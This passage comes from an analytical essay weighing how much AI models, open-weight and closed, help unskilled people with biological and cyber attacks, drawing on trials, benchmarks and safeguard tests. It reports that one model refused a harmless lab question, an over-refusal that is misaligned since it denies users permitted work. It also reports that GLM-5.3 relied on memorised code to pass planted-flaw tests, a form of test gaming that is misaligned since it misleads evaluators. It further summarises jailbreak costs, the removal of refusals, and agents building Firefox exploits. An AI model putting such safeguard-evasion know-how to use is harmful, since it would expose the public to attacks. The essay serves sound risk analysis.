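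That finding complicates the usual concern with complete beginners. OpenAI's 2024 study also suggested larger gains for experts than for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. If this pattern holds generally, the first dangerous increase in ability may come among people with some laboratory training, who are far fewer than novices but can recognise a bad suggestion and already have the manual skills.

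Anthropic was not fully certain whether Mythos 5 would significantly help someone with a basic technical background produce and use a known weapon, so it treated the model as if it would and gave the public a version with filters that block dangerous requests. As with the small trials in 2025, the company acted before it had proof.

### Evidence about open-weight models

Active Site's participants used only closed models. The results probably also apply to the best open-weight models of that summer, because the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could train was about as capable in biology as o3, which some participants had used. Both open and closed models had improved by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

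*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) is a small comparison of more recent models by a researcher who was annoyed by refusals. An expert molecular biologist wrote a harmless question about preparing medical samples and graded the answers. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 at its highest setting and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85%, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The closed model Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds.

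The comparison shows that open models could produce work of the same standard on at least one specialised subject. However, a single question with one judge cannot rank models, and writing a good literature summary is not the same as helping someone do lab work. The refusal also suggests that overly strict filters may drive some honest users to open models, even if the filters stop a few dangerous people.

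Better evidence would take time. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The essay for METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. The proposal explicitly excludes releases that a developer cannot reverse, because it relies on developers strengthening a model's safeguards if a trial finds more danger than expected. A developer publishing weights would have to wait for the trial's results, or set a limit on the quicker tests low enough to allow for what a trial might later find.

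## Whether AI lets unskilled people hack

In a randomised trial of hacking, people with AI did not complete significantly more of the work than people without it, much as in Active Site's biology trial. The hacking result went out of date faster. Participants had used 2025 chatbots as advisers, and four weeks after RAND published the findings in May 2026, it reported that AI agents could carry out the same attacks almost unaided. An unskilled person who wants to break into a computer may no longer have to learn how, but an agent costs money to run and still leaves parts of the crime to its user.

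### RAND's trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that AISI commissioned, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers sorted 157 participants by skill, from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

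Participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that makes up a complete attack. The chains involved working across a network, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. At every skill level, AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole chain. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

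On the easiest chain, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' by 5. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow people finish who would otherwise have given up, the true gain in speed was larger than measured.

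An 18-point gain for novices would matter a great deal, but the trial is too small to show reliably whether it is real. If half of the participants were novices and about half of those finished the easiest chain, the trial would have had about 39 novices with AI and 39 without, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points either way. The margin on the difference between the novices' 18-point gain and the technical participants' 5-point gain would be about 31 points. The technical participants may also have had less room to improve on an easy task.

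The companies' safeguards also slowed down the people using AI. Half of them encountered refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. The same models without safeguards might have helped more, so the trial's results apply better to hosted chatbots than to equally capable open-weight models.

### Getting started and getting through

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gives beginners enough basic skill or encouragement to start and keep going. "Execution" uplift would instead improve their performance at every stage of the attack.

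An attacker has to complete every task in the chain, so a little help with each task can matter more than a lot of help with one. In a hypothetical chain of five tasks, a novice has a 50% chance of completing the first and a 60% chance of completing each of the other four, and so finishes the chain 6.5% of the time. If AI raises the chance at the first task to 90% and does nothing else, the novice finishes 11.7% of the time. If AI instead adds 15 percentage points at every task, the novice finishes 20.6% of the time.

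By helping beginners get started, AI may still do harm outside a trial, where nobody recruits participants and many people give up before they begin. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the growth in attacks by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes. If both rose by half, there would be 2.25 times as many attacks. Among the model's scenarios, the largest increases were in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) by the least capable attackers and in data theft by attackers one level above them. The model predicted fewer espionage attacks by the most capable groups. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they are consistent with the worry that AI will bring in newcomers.

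### Code for people who can't write it

Hackers have long used the term "script kiddie" for someone who attacks computers using other people's programs, with little understanding of how those programs work. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, presents a benchmark of eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt. Experts checked that each step was feasible. The benchmark measures whether models will help with a harmful project when each request looks harmless by itself, and whether the resulting code works.

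Ten models from mid-2025 rarely refused the individual steps, even though they recognised the danger when asked about it separately. Most produced complete, working code. Che and colleagues then tested how much the code helped 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71).

The group with code did better on seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and the tasks were independent, a result at least that good would happen about 3.5% of the time. But a second analysis, which treated each task as a separate small study, found no significant effect. It estimated that a person with the code would outperform a person without it 59% of the time, with an interval from 46% to 72%. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

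Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of their gap to the top performers on average. Che and colleagues conclude that models help weaker people most. Some of this improvement may not be due to the models, because an analysis that singles out weak performers will include some who merely had a bad day and would probably have done better the next time without help.

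### Beginners, experts and agents

Hacking contests suggest that AI helps skilled teams more than unskilled ones. Hack The Box, which runs such contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that the teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time. Among elite teams the figure was as high as 4.1, while less skilled teams did worse with AI than experienced teams did. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that in another of the company's contests, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents and most of the weaker teams did not.

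Teams in these contests chose whether to use AI, and the good ones may simply have adopted it sooner. RAND's trial avoids this problem because it assigned AI at random. The results may also be compatible, since beginners have a lot to gain on easy tasks, while on hard ones AI may help only people who could already do most of the work without it.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 participants through a 24-hour student contest at an American university, with 17 newly written challenges, and read the 2,299 messages exchanged with an AI assistant. Novices gave the assistant too little information, or repeated the same question in the hope of a better answer. The results in this contest also supported Zhang's distinction between knowing the subject and knowing how to use AI. Some people with little knowledge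 of hacking and a lot of practice with AI scored well, while people with moderate hacking knowledge and little practice with AI solved few challenges.

Teams gave the assistant larger tasks as the hours passed. Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human direction. The best agent solved 12 of the 17 and would have come second, with $96.32 in computing costs and in about a fifth of the time. Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent available to anyone by subscription, solved 11 with the same model. With a much weaker model, both agents solved only 3. The participants had blamed the AI for much of their trouble, but an agent that wrote its own instructions did better than most of the human teams.

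The best agent still did better with human help. When its developers gave it occasional guidance on the five challenges it had failed, it solved two more and reached first place. On one of those two, the agent had used up its budget trying to fix a program that could never run in its test environment. Someone experienced in that kind of work then told it to try another approach, but a novice might not have noticed the problem.

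### Whether the 2025 trial still sets a limit

RAND also gave the challenges from its trial to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that it solved every one in under an hour, including those that almost nobody in the trial had solved, for a total of less than $20. The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the researchers did little except step in when a process got stuck.

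The trial therefore doesn't show the most that unskilled people can do with current AI, though it is still a fairly good measure of how much a 2025 chatbot helped someone who did the work by hand. Citing it as evidence that AI doesn't help novices hack means relying on results from older systems, whose successors have already passed the same test.

RAND used newer models and also let them act on their own, so it's less clear which change made the difference. The student contest suggests both mattered. Agents beat most people who had an assistant to talk to, but an agent with a weak model was nearly useless.

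The new result is also limited because the operators were researchers. Sperisen and colleagues assume that a novice would do equally well once Claude Code was installed. That is plausible, given how little the researchers did, but they haven't tested it. There is very little other direct evidence about beginners using agents. For instance, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed a single student with no hacking experience.

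The targets also had weaknesses by design, and nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. Sperisen and colleagues say that such exercises are becoming too easy to measure anything useful and that future tests need active defenders. They add that testing only attacks leaves out any help AI gives defenders. Even so, they think it reasonable to assume that novices can break into many systems that lack the latest security updates, or will be able to very soon.

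Tests on more realistic targets have had mixed results. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* reports that a specially built agent called ARTEMIS found nine weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines, outperforming nine of ten professionals. SC Media describes another case in which an agent spent an hour and about 500 actions investigating a suspicious event without finding the cause, which a human analyst found in about five minutes. The researchers in that case concluded that agents do offensive work cheaply when they have a clear target and enough direction. Unskilled operators would have particular trouble giving that direction.

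RAND's agent ran on closed models, so Anthropic could in principle have seen what it was doing and stopped it. That protection was already weakening when RAND published the result in June 2026. That same month, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that matched Opus 4.6 in AISI's narrow hacking tests.

### What a successful attack costs

When an agent does the work, the operator's skill has much less effect on the result, so the average cost of a success is a more useful measure than how much AI improves a person's performance. That cost is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. If an attempt costs $20 and works one time in 50, a success costs $1,000 on average, which a beginner can pay as easily as an expert can.

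More money can also get an attacker further, because it pays for more computation. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further into simulated networks the more computation they could use, with no sign of levelling off at the budgets tested. The relationship was logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in computation added about the same number of steps.

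Mozilla publishes repairs to the code of its Firefox browser, which about 200 million people use, before those repairs reach users. A capable attacker can sometimes work out from a repair what is wrong with the version still in use. That used to take expertise and time. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 did it by itself in an Epoch AI experiment, for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026.

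In each case the model produced a web page that copied a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours that Epoch AI allowed. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model worked without further help after an initial instruction.

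The researchers used hosted copies of the model, and no provider's safeguards stopped them, including Z.ai's own. They described the task as a security exercise, but say that a real attacker would otherwise have looked the same.

The $1,000 price doesn't include early trials or the building of a realistic test environment. Counting these, Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, or about $17,000 for each version. A criminal wouldn't need to spend all of that, since part of it went on recreating earlier versions of Firefox and the information available at the time. But some of it probably paid for AI researchers to learn how to get good results from the model. Ament and colleagues designed the experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they didn't have one do the work.

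The six successes are also weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. The versions came in three pairs, each a main release followed by a small update. The attacks on the most recent versions all depended on an additional, previously unreported flaw, and KIberblick writes that the model found this same flaw again in every attempt. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make further attacks of this kind harder, but it is not known whether they would still succeed.

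GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing, enough for a hundred successes against Firefox at the later price. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might get a different result. The failure still shows that a large budget can't yet replace skill against every target. A beginner who chose Chrome could have spent the same amount without learning whether they were close to succeeding.

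Earlier in the year, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) did similar work with closed models in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They gave 21 recently patched Windows flaws to Claude Mythos Preview, which built complete exploits for eight of them at about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, built none, even with its safeguards off. In an older study the researchers cite, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

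| Test | Model | Outcome | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student contest (Tang and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 of 17 challenges | $96 in all |
| RAND's challenges (Sperisen and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | All solved | Under $20 in all |
| Windows flaws (Xiao and colleagues) | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 of 21 exploited | About $2,000 per success |
| Firefox (Ament and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 6 of 6 versions | About $1,000 per success, after the set-up |
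| Chrome (Ament and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | No comparable success | About $100,000 |

Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator can now do this "with no specialized expertise". They may be right, but their evidence is about models, and specialists chose the flaws, prepared the files and built the machines on which the model could check its work. Still, someone has to do this preparation only once. If a skilled person packages it as a program and shares it, a beginner needs only the money for computing, just as script kiddies have always relied on other people's work.

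Models may also be worse at finding flaws in obscure software than these results suggest. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in public code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, Irregular found that the model had used code memorised during training. Firefox's code is public and famous, so memorisation may have helped there too, although a model can't have memorised repairs that Mozilla published after its training. In separate tests of whole attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.3 did not refuse any requests and completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

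### What the operator still has to supply

Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker with a working exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Someone with a Firefox exploit has to attract visitors to a web page that carries it, as Lambert noted, and to do it quickly. Firefox now ships updates every week, so an exploit that takes two days to build is useful for about five more, or longer against people who are slow to update. Building a new exploit for every weekly version at $1,000 each would cost about $52,000 a year.

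Finding a target is much easier for an attacker who doesn't care whom they hit. A particular bank may be well defended, but an AI agent can try one neglected system after another until it breaks into one. Small organisations with old equipment and no security staff are the most likely victims of unskilled attackers, and the passive targets in RAND's challenges are more like these organisations' systems than a bank's.

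In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels to study how criminals were using AI. In their account, most cybercrime runs on ready-made code and hired services, and technical skill is a fairly minor part of it. They see a larger obstacle in the dull work of administration, handling customers and turning stolen goods into usable money while police and service providers try to prevent it.

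Unskilled people on the forums got little from AI programming tools that they couldn't get from ready-made scripts. The people who benefited were mostly skilled already and used AI for routine programming. Hughes and colleagues found more change in automated activities such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams. They also doubt that AI will replace the forums as a place to learn, because newcomers join for company and status as well as knowledge.

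This is a useful correction to laboratory results, which seldom compare AI with what criminals can already buy. A beginner who can rent a working attack gains little from a model that writes one. But the study appeared in March 2026, before RAND's follow-up and the releases of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so it mainly describes people using AI as a programming assistant. It also covers people who talk to other criminals, and might miss someone who works alone at home with an agent and has no need to join a forum.

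Agents could also take over some of the business work. Hughes and colleagues expect criminals to adopt the same administration and translation tools that legitimate firms use, and describe an extreme possibility in which a whole criminal gang is packaged as software. They found no sign of it yet. For now, a newcomer can buy many of the missing services, but they cost money, and a buyer cheated by a dishonest seller can't go to court.

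The difficulty of making money from an attack holds back only attackers who want money. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital's computers out of anger or ideology doesn't have to sell anything or manage customers. They still have to find a way in and reach systems that matter, but a cheap AI agent removes a larger share of their difficulties than of a thief's.

Avoiding arrest is hard to delegate to an AI agent, since a beginner can't tell whether the agent has been careful. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), an attacker with little skill used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to break into 14 companies and left more than 1,000 agent sessions on a server, where researchers recovered them. Using a private copy of an open-weight model would keep such records from the developer, but it wouldn't hide the traces an intruder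 leaves on a victim's network or the payments that follow.

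## What open weights add when chatbots are already free

A private copy of an open-weight model gives a would-be attacker an advantage only if a free chatbot would have hindered them. Nobody has counted how many attackers hosted services turn away. Researchers have instead measured how often models refuse harmful requests and how hard it is to get past their safeguards. The best-guarded closed models do much better on both measures than most open-weight ones, but some closed models also do badly.

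### Which safeguards survive publication

A company that runs a chatbot can combine at least seven safeguards. Only one of them, the refusals trained into the model, comes with the weights, and people who have the weights can remove it.

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Turn away some requests | Work until somebody removes them |
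| Filters on requests and answers | Apply to every user | Work only if the user switches them on |
| Monitoring | The developer can see patterns of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Bans | End an account | Impossible |
| Identity checks | Can limit sensitive uses to known people | Impossible |
| Repair after a failure | Reaches everyone at once | Reaches only people who choose the new version |
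| Withdrawal | Ends access | Leaves existing copies working |

A developer can publish a filter alongside an open model. Mistral has released one called Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A school or a hosting company might well use it, but someone planning a crime would leave it off. Monitoring also depends on whoever runs the model. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running GLM-5.2 themselves must take over access control and record-keeping. A bank can do that for its employees, but nobody monitors an attacker who runs the model alone.

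Monitoring can also teach defenders how criminals work. Saxe cites Anthropic's published accounts of criminals and spies who had its models carry out successive stages of an attack. Anthropic could write these accounts because the activity took place on its own service.

Banning someone from a free chatbot does little by itself, because they can often open another account. Identity checks are harder to get around. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models best at building exploits, whereas Z.ai's limits on GLM-5.3 were only temporary, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

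Open-weight models are harder to repair after release than closed ones. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems* contrasts this with the larger version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and that OpenAI could not have taken back.

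Even with a closed model, the company has to know about a failure before it can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, once they know about it. They add that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

Withdrawing a closed model also has the advantage that the company can reverse it. After Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in June 2026, US officials allowed a limited return of the Mythos models, according to eWeek.

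### How often models refuse

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI doesn't sell a rival model, though its head, Henry Papadatos, has argued that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. A model that refuses a security test, as Opus 4.7 did, may also refuse honest security staff.

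The evidence in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more mixed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, sent the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then repeated them using the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without an openly malicious purpose.

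GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so some of the extra answers may have been useless to a novice.

SaferAI's and CAISI's findings are compatible if GLM-5.2's refusals depend mostly on users' stated purpose. The model would probably refuse to help someone who announced a plan to attack a hospital, but would often do the same technical work for someone who gave no explanation.

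CAISI compared the models under conditions close to those a real attacker would face. It ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter. It left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so the results understate how far an attacker with an altered copy could get. CAISI is part of a government that sees Chinese AI as a competitor, but it also reported that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. In a later joint test with AISI, CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to build exploits either.

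Anthropic has a more direct conflict of interest, because it sells closed models in competition with Z.ai. In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic tried three techniques 50 times each, and GLM-5.3 complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of the runs (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*).

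Two of those techniques need more control over a model than Anthropic gives its customers, so an outsider could not try them on Claude. That is an advantage of closed models, but it means only the 64% figure compares how well the two companies' models resist the same attack. With 50 runs, that figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. If Claude also had 50 runs, its true failure rate could still be around 6%, even with no recorded failures.

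Anthropic spent roughly $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, and it estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% before, and did no worse on science questions. Gopal and colleagues paid about $200 to alter Llama 2 three years earlier, so the price has risen for the strongest open models. But most people would never have to pay it, because others put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

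Anyone with suitable hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat most of the test, but outsiders have a harder time checking the part about Claude.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models for the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Of those models, 23 were open-weight. Every prompt was a single request for help with terrorism, without a jailbreak or a follow-up question. Some prompts stated a harmful purpose, some gave no clear purpose and others presented the user as a researcher.

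Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would have found. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they warned the user about the danger but still supplied the content. They complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those in which the user claimed to be doing research. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of requests about topics such as planning and avoiding detection.

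Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best on the benchmark, so it doesn't show that closed models are always safer. But two other open models whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Falcon3's good score is therefore reassuring only when people use the model as published.

The overall figure of almost a third gives a small, obscure model the same weight as a famous one, so it does not estimate what a typical user would experience. People who could ask follow-up questions would probably have obtained more help. But Tech Against Terrorism judged written answers and did not test whether anyone could act on them. The organization has no model to sell, but it wants developers to adopt this kind of testing.

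### When closed models fail

The nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading closed models in 2026. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI combined published jailbreaks with a few of its own to make about 1,500 attacks. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as those that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemistry or hacking.

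FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find one. For Grok, $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that worked in every subject tested, and $24 was enough for one that worked in hacking. The cost was under $300 for Gemini and probably more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

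These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so a beginner starting with nothing might spend much more. They overstate what experts would spend, because experts can learn from each refusal and improve the next attempt. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that AISI had eventually broken the safeguards of every leading system it tested. This took from ten minutes for some harmful content to five hours for biological misuse, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Within half a year, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. That increase matters even if every model can be broken, because seven hours of an expert's time is a much greater obstacle than ten minutes.

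AISI also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards. AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem, so it is uncertain whether the update worked.

How much danger an open model adds depends on how much help closed services already give, because someone refused by Claude can try Grok. Suppose again that 1,000 people attempt an attack and that full help raises their chance of success from 1% to 20%. If closed services together helped only 10% of these people, 29 would succeed, and an equally capable open model that everyone could use would raise that number to 200. But if one careless company already helped 90% of them, 181 would succeed without open weights, and publishing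 the model would add only 19.

Conversely, a company that strengthens its chatbot's safeguards prevents little harm if a comparable open model is available without them. But xAI and Google can fix their services, and the fix would apply to every user.

People also resell access to closed models, so someone who has lost an account or would fail an identity check can use another person's. The company can still close that account, and because it receives the requests, the buyer has less secrecy than with a private copy of an open model.

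### Who gives up

The trials of novices give conflicting evidence on how much safeguards hinder users. Half of the RAND participants with AI met refusals, but about nine in ten participants in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. No participant in either study had a real target.

A barrier that skilled people can get past may still stop many unskilled people. An expert usually needs help with only a few steps and can manage without it if the model refuses, but a beginner may have no other way to complete the refused step.

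Beginners also have to ask for more help, which gives the company more chances to notice them. If each harmful request had a 2% chance of leading to a ban, an expert who made 20 requests would have a 33% chance of losing the account, and a beginner who made 200 would have a 98% chance. Both could open new accounts, but the beginner would have to do so more often. This example treats each request separately, whereas real monitoring looks for patterns.

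Copying a posted jailbreak takes little skill, which weakens this argument. However, the developer of a hosted model can also find a public jailbreak and block it. The same jailbreak keeps working on an open model as long as people have copies of that version. Blocking public jailbreaks therefore hinders beginners who rely on other people's methods more than it hinders experts who can find new ones themselves.

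People who persist after repeated refusals may also be the most dangerous. A service that discouraged nine out of ten beginners would prevent a great deal of harm from small frauds, but that would be much less reassuring if the tenth were trying to start an epidemic.

### Using a large open model without much skill

Running a large open model privately is still hard for beginners, who would have to rent data-centre processors. Anthropic's figures for altering GLM-5.3 imply a price of about $2 per processor per hour, or about $380 a day for a machine with eight processors. Many would-be attackers could afford a few days, but a beginner would still have to do the technical work.

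A free chatbot can help with much of this, since installing a model is legitimate. An unskilled person who downloads an altered copy from a stranger also has difficulty telling whether it works properly. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, though Anthropic saw no such loss on science questions.

Hardware will probably become less of an obstacle. A Lawfare commentator wants governments to prepare for a time when everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Until then, the cheapest way for a beginner to use one of the largest open models is through a third-party host.

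A hosted open model can be as easy to use as a free chatbot but have fewer safeguards. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open models, and no host stopped Epoch AI's work on Firefox. AISI estimates that one long attempt to break into a simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost $46 at Z.ai's own prices, though other hosts may charge more or less.

A host could still restore most of the safeguards that publishing the weights removes, but a customer it refused could go to a competitor, much as someone refused by Claude can try Grok. The worst case for misuse by beginners would be a host in a country with weak policing that offered a strong model with its refusals removed. Its customers would need no hardware and almost no skill, but they would have to trust its owner with their requests and payments, and police who seized its servers might obtain records of both.

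## How far open models trail closed ones, and how defenders use the time

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months on general tests (as of the end of 2026) and by roughly four to seven months in hacking. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that an open-weight model helps an attacker as much as a closed one would. During the months between, an attacker who wants the newest abilities has to get past a company's safeguards, while defenders can use the same abilities to repair their systems. The delay helps little unless defenders finish enough of these repairs before an open model catches up.

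### How researchers measure the gap

The usual way to measure the gap is to test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that did as well, and count the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the month since.

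Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The ability was available only in closed models for 64 days. On 3 December, the best open model matched a closed model from 93 days earlier, and this second figure grows by one every day until someone publishes a stronger open model. If each new leading open model started 64 days behind and the next one came four months later, the gap would average about four months.

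Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. So when a company postpones releasing a closed model, the measured gap shrinks even if no open model has improved. This may have happened in 2026, since Axios reported in August that some American companies were slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese companies kept releasing models.

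The gap is longer for someone with only a home computer. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched the best closed models within a year.

### Why the estimates differ

Several groups estimated how far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models when it came out in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives the shortest estimate, using another Artificial Analysis index. The other estimates come from AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers.

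| Test | Closed model that did about as well | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The results for DeepSeek V4-Pro vary even more. It was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and five months behind on AISI's short tasks. On a simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking when it was released.

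Easy tests hide differences between models. In CAISI's testing, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on school mathematics competition problems, and three leading closed models scored between 97.1% and 100%. On a much harder test, converting programs from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Claude Mythos Preview.

CAISI wrote the second test itself and has not published it, which may also matter. Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, either deliberately or by accident when the questions appear in its training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming ability, but CAISI found it significantly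 worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. Private tests may also be harder, so training for the public ones may not explain the whole difference.

Long tasks widen the gap because small differences in per-step reliability compound. If a closed model completes each step of an attack 98% of the time and an open one 94%, the closed model would finish 52% of its 32-step attempts and the open one only 14%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) offers a vaguer explanation, that open models can appear strong but generalise less well. AISI could not tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they were bad at sustaining a long task.

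Open models may trail closed ones in hacking partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival's model trained on Claude's answers would learn little from them about building exploits. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking ability to open ones.

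The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the average gap in general ability since January, and Epoch AI later estimated a longer gap in hacking, which fits the explanation. But Epoch AI also found a gap of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, which no filter blocks. And for GLM-5.2, CAISI found a longer gap in overall ability than in hacking, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

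### Hacking tests from July to October

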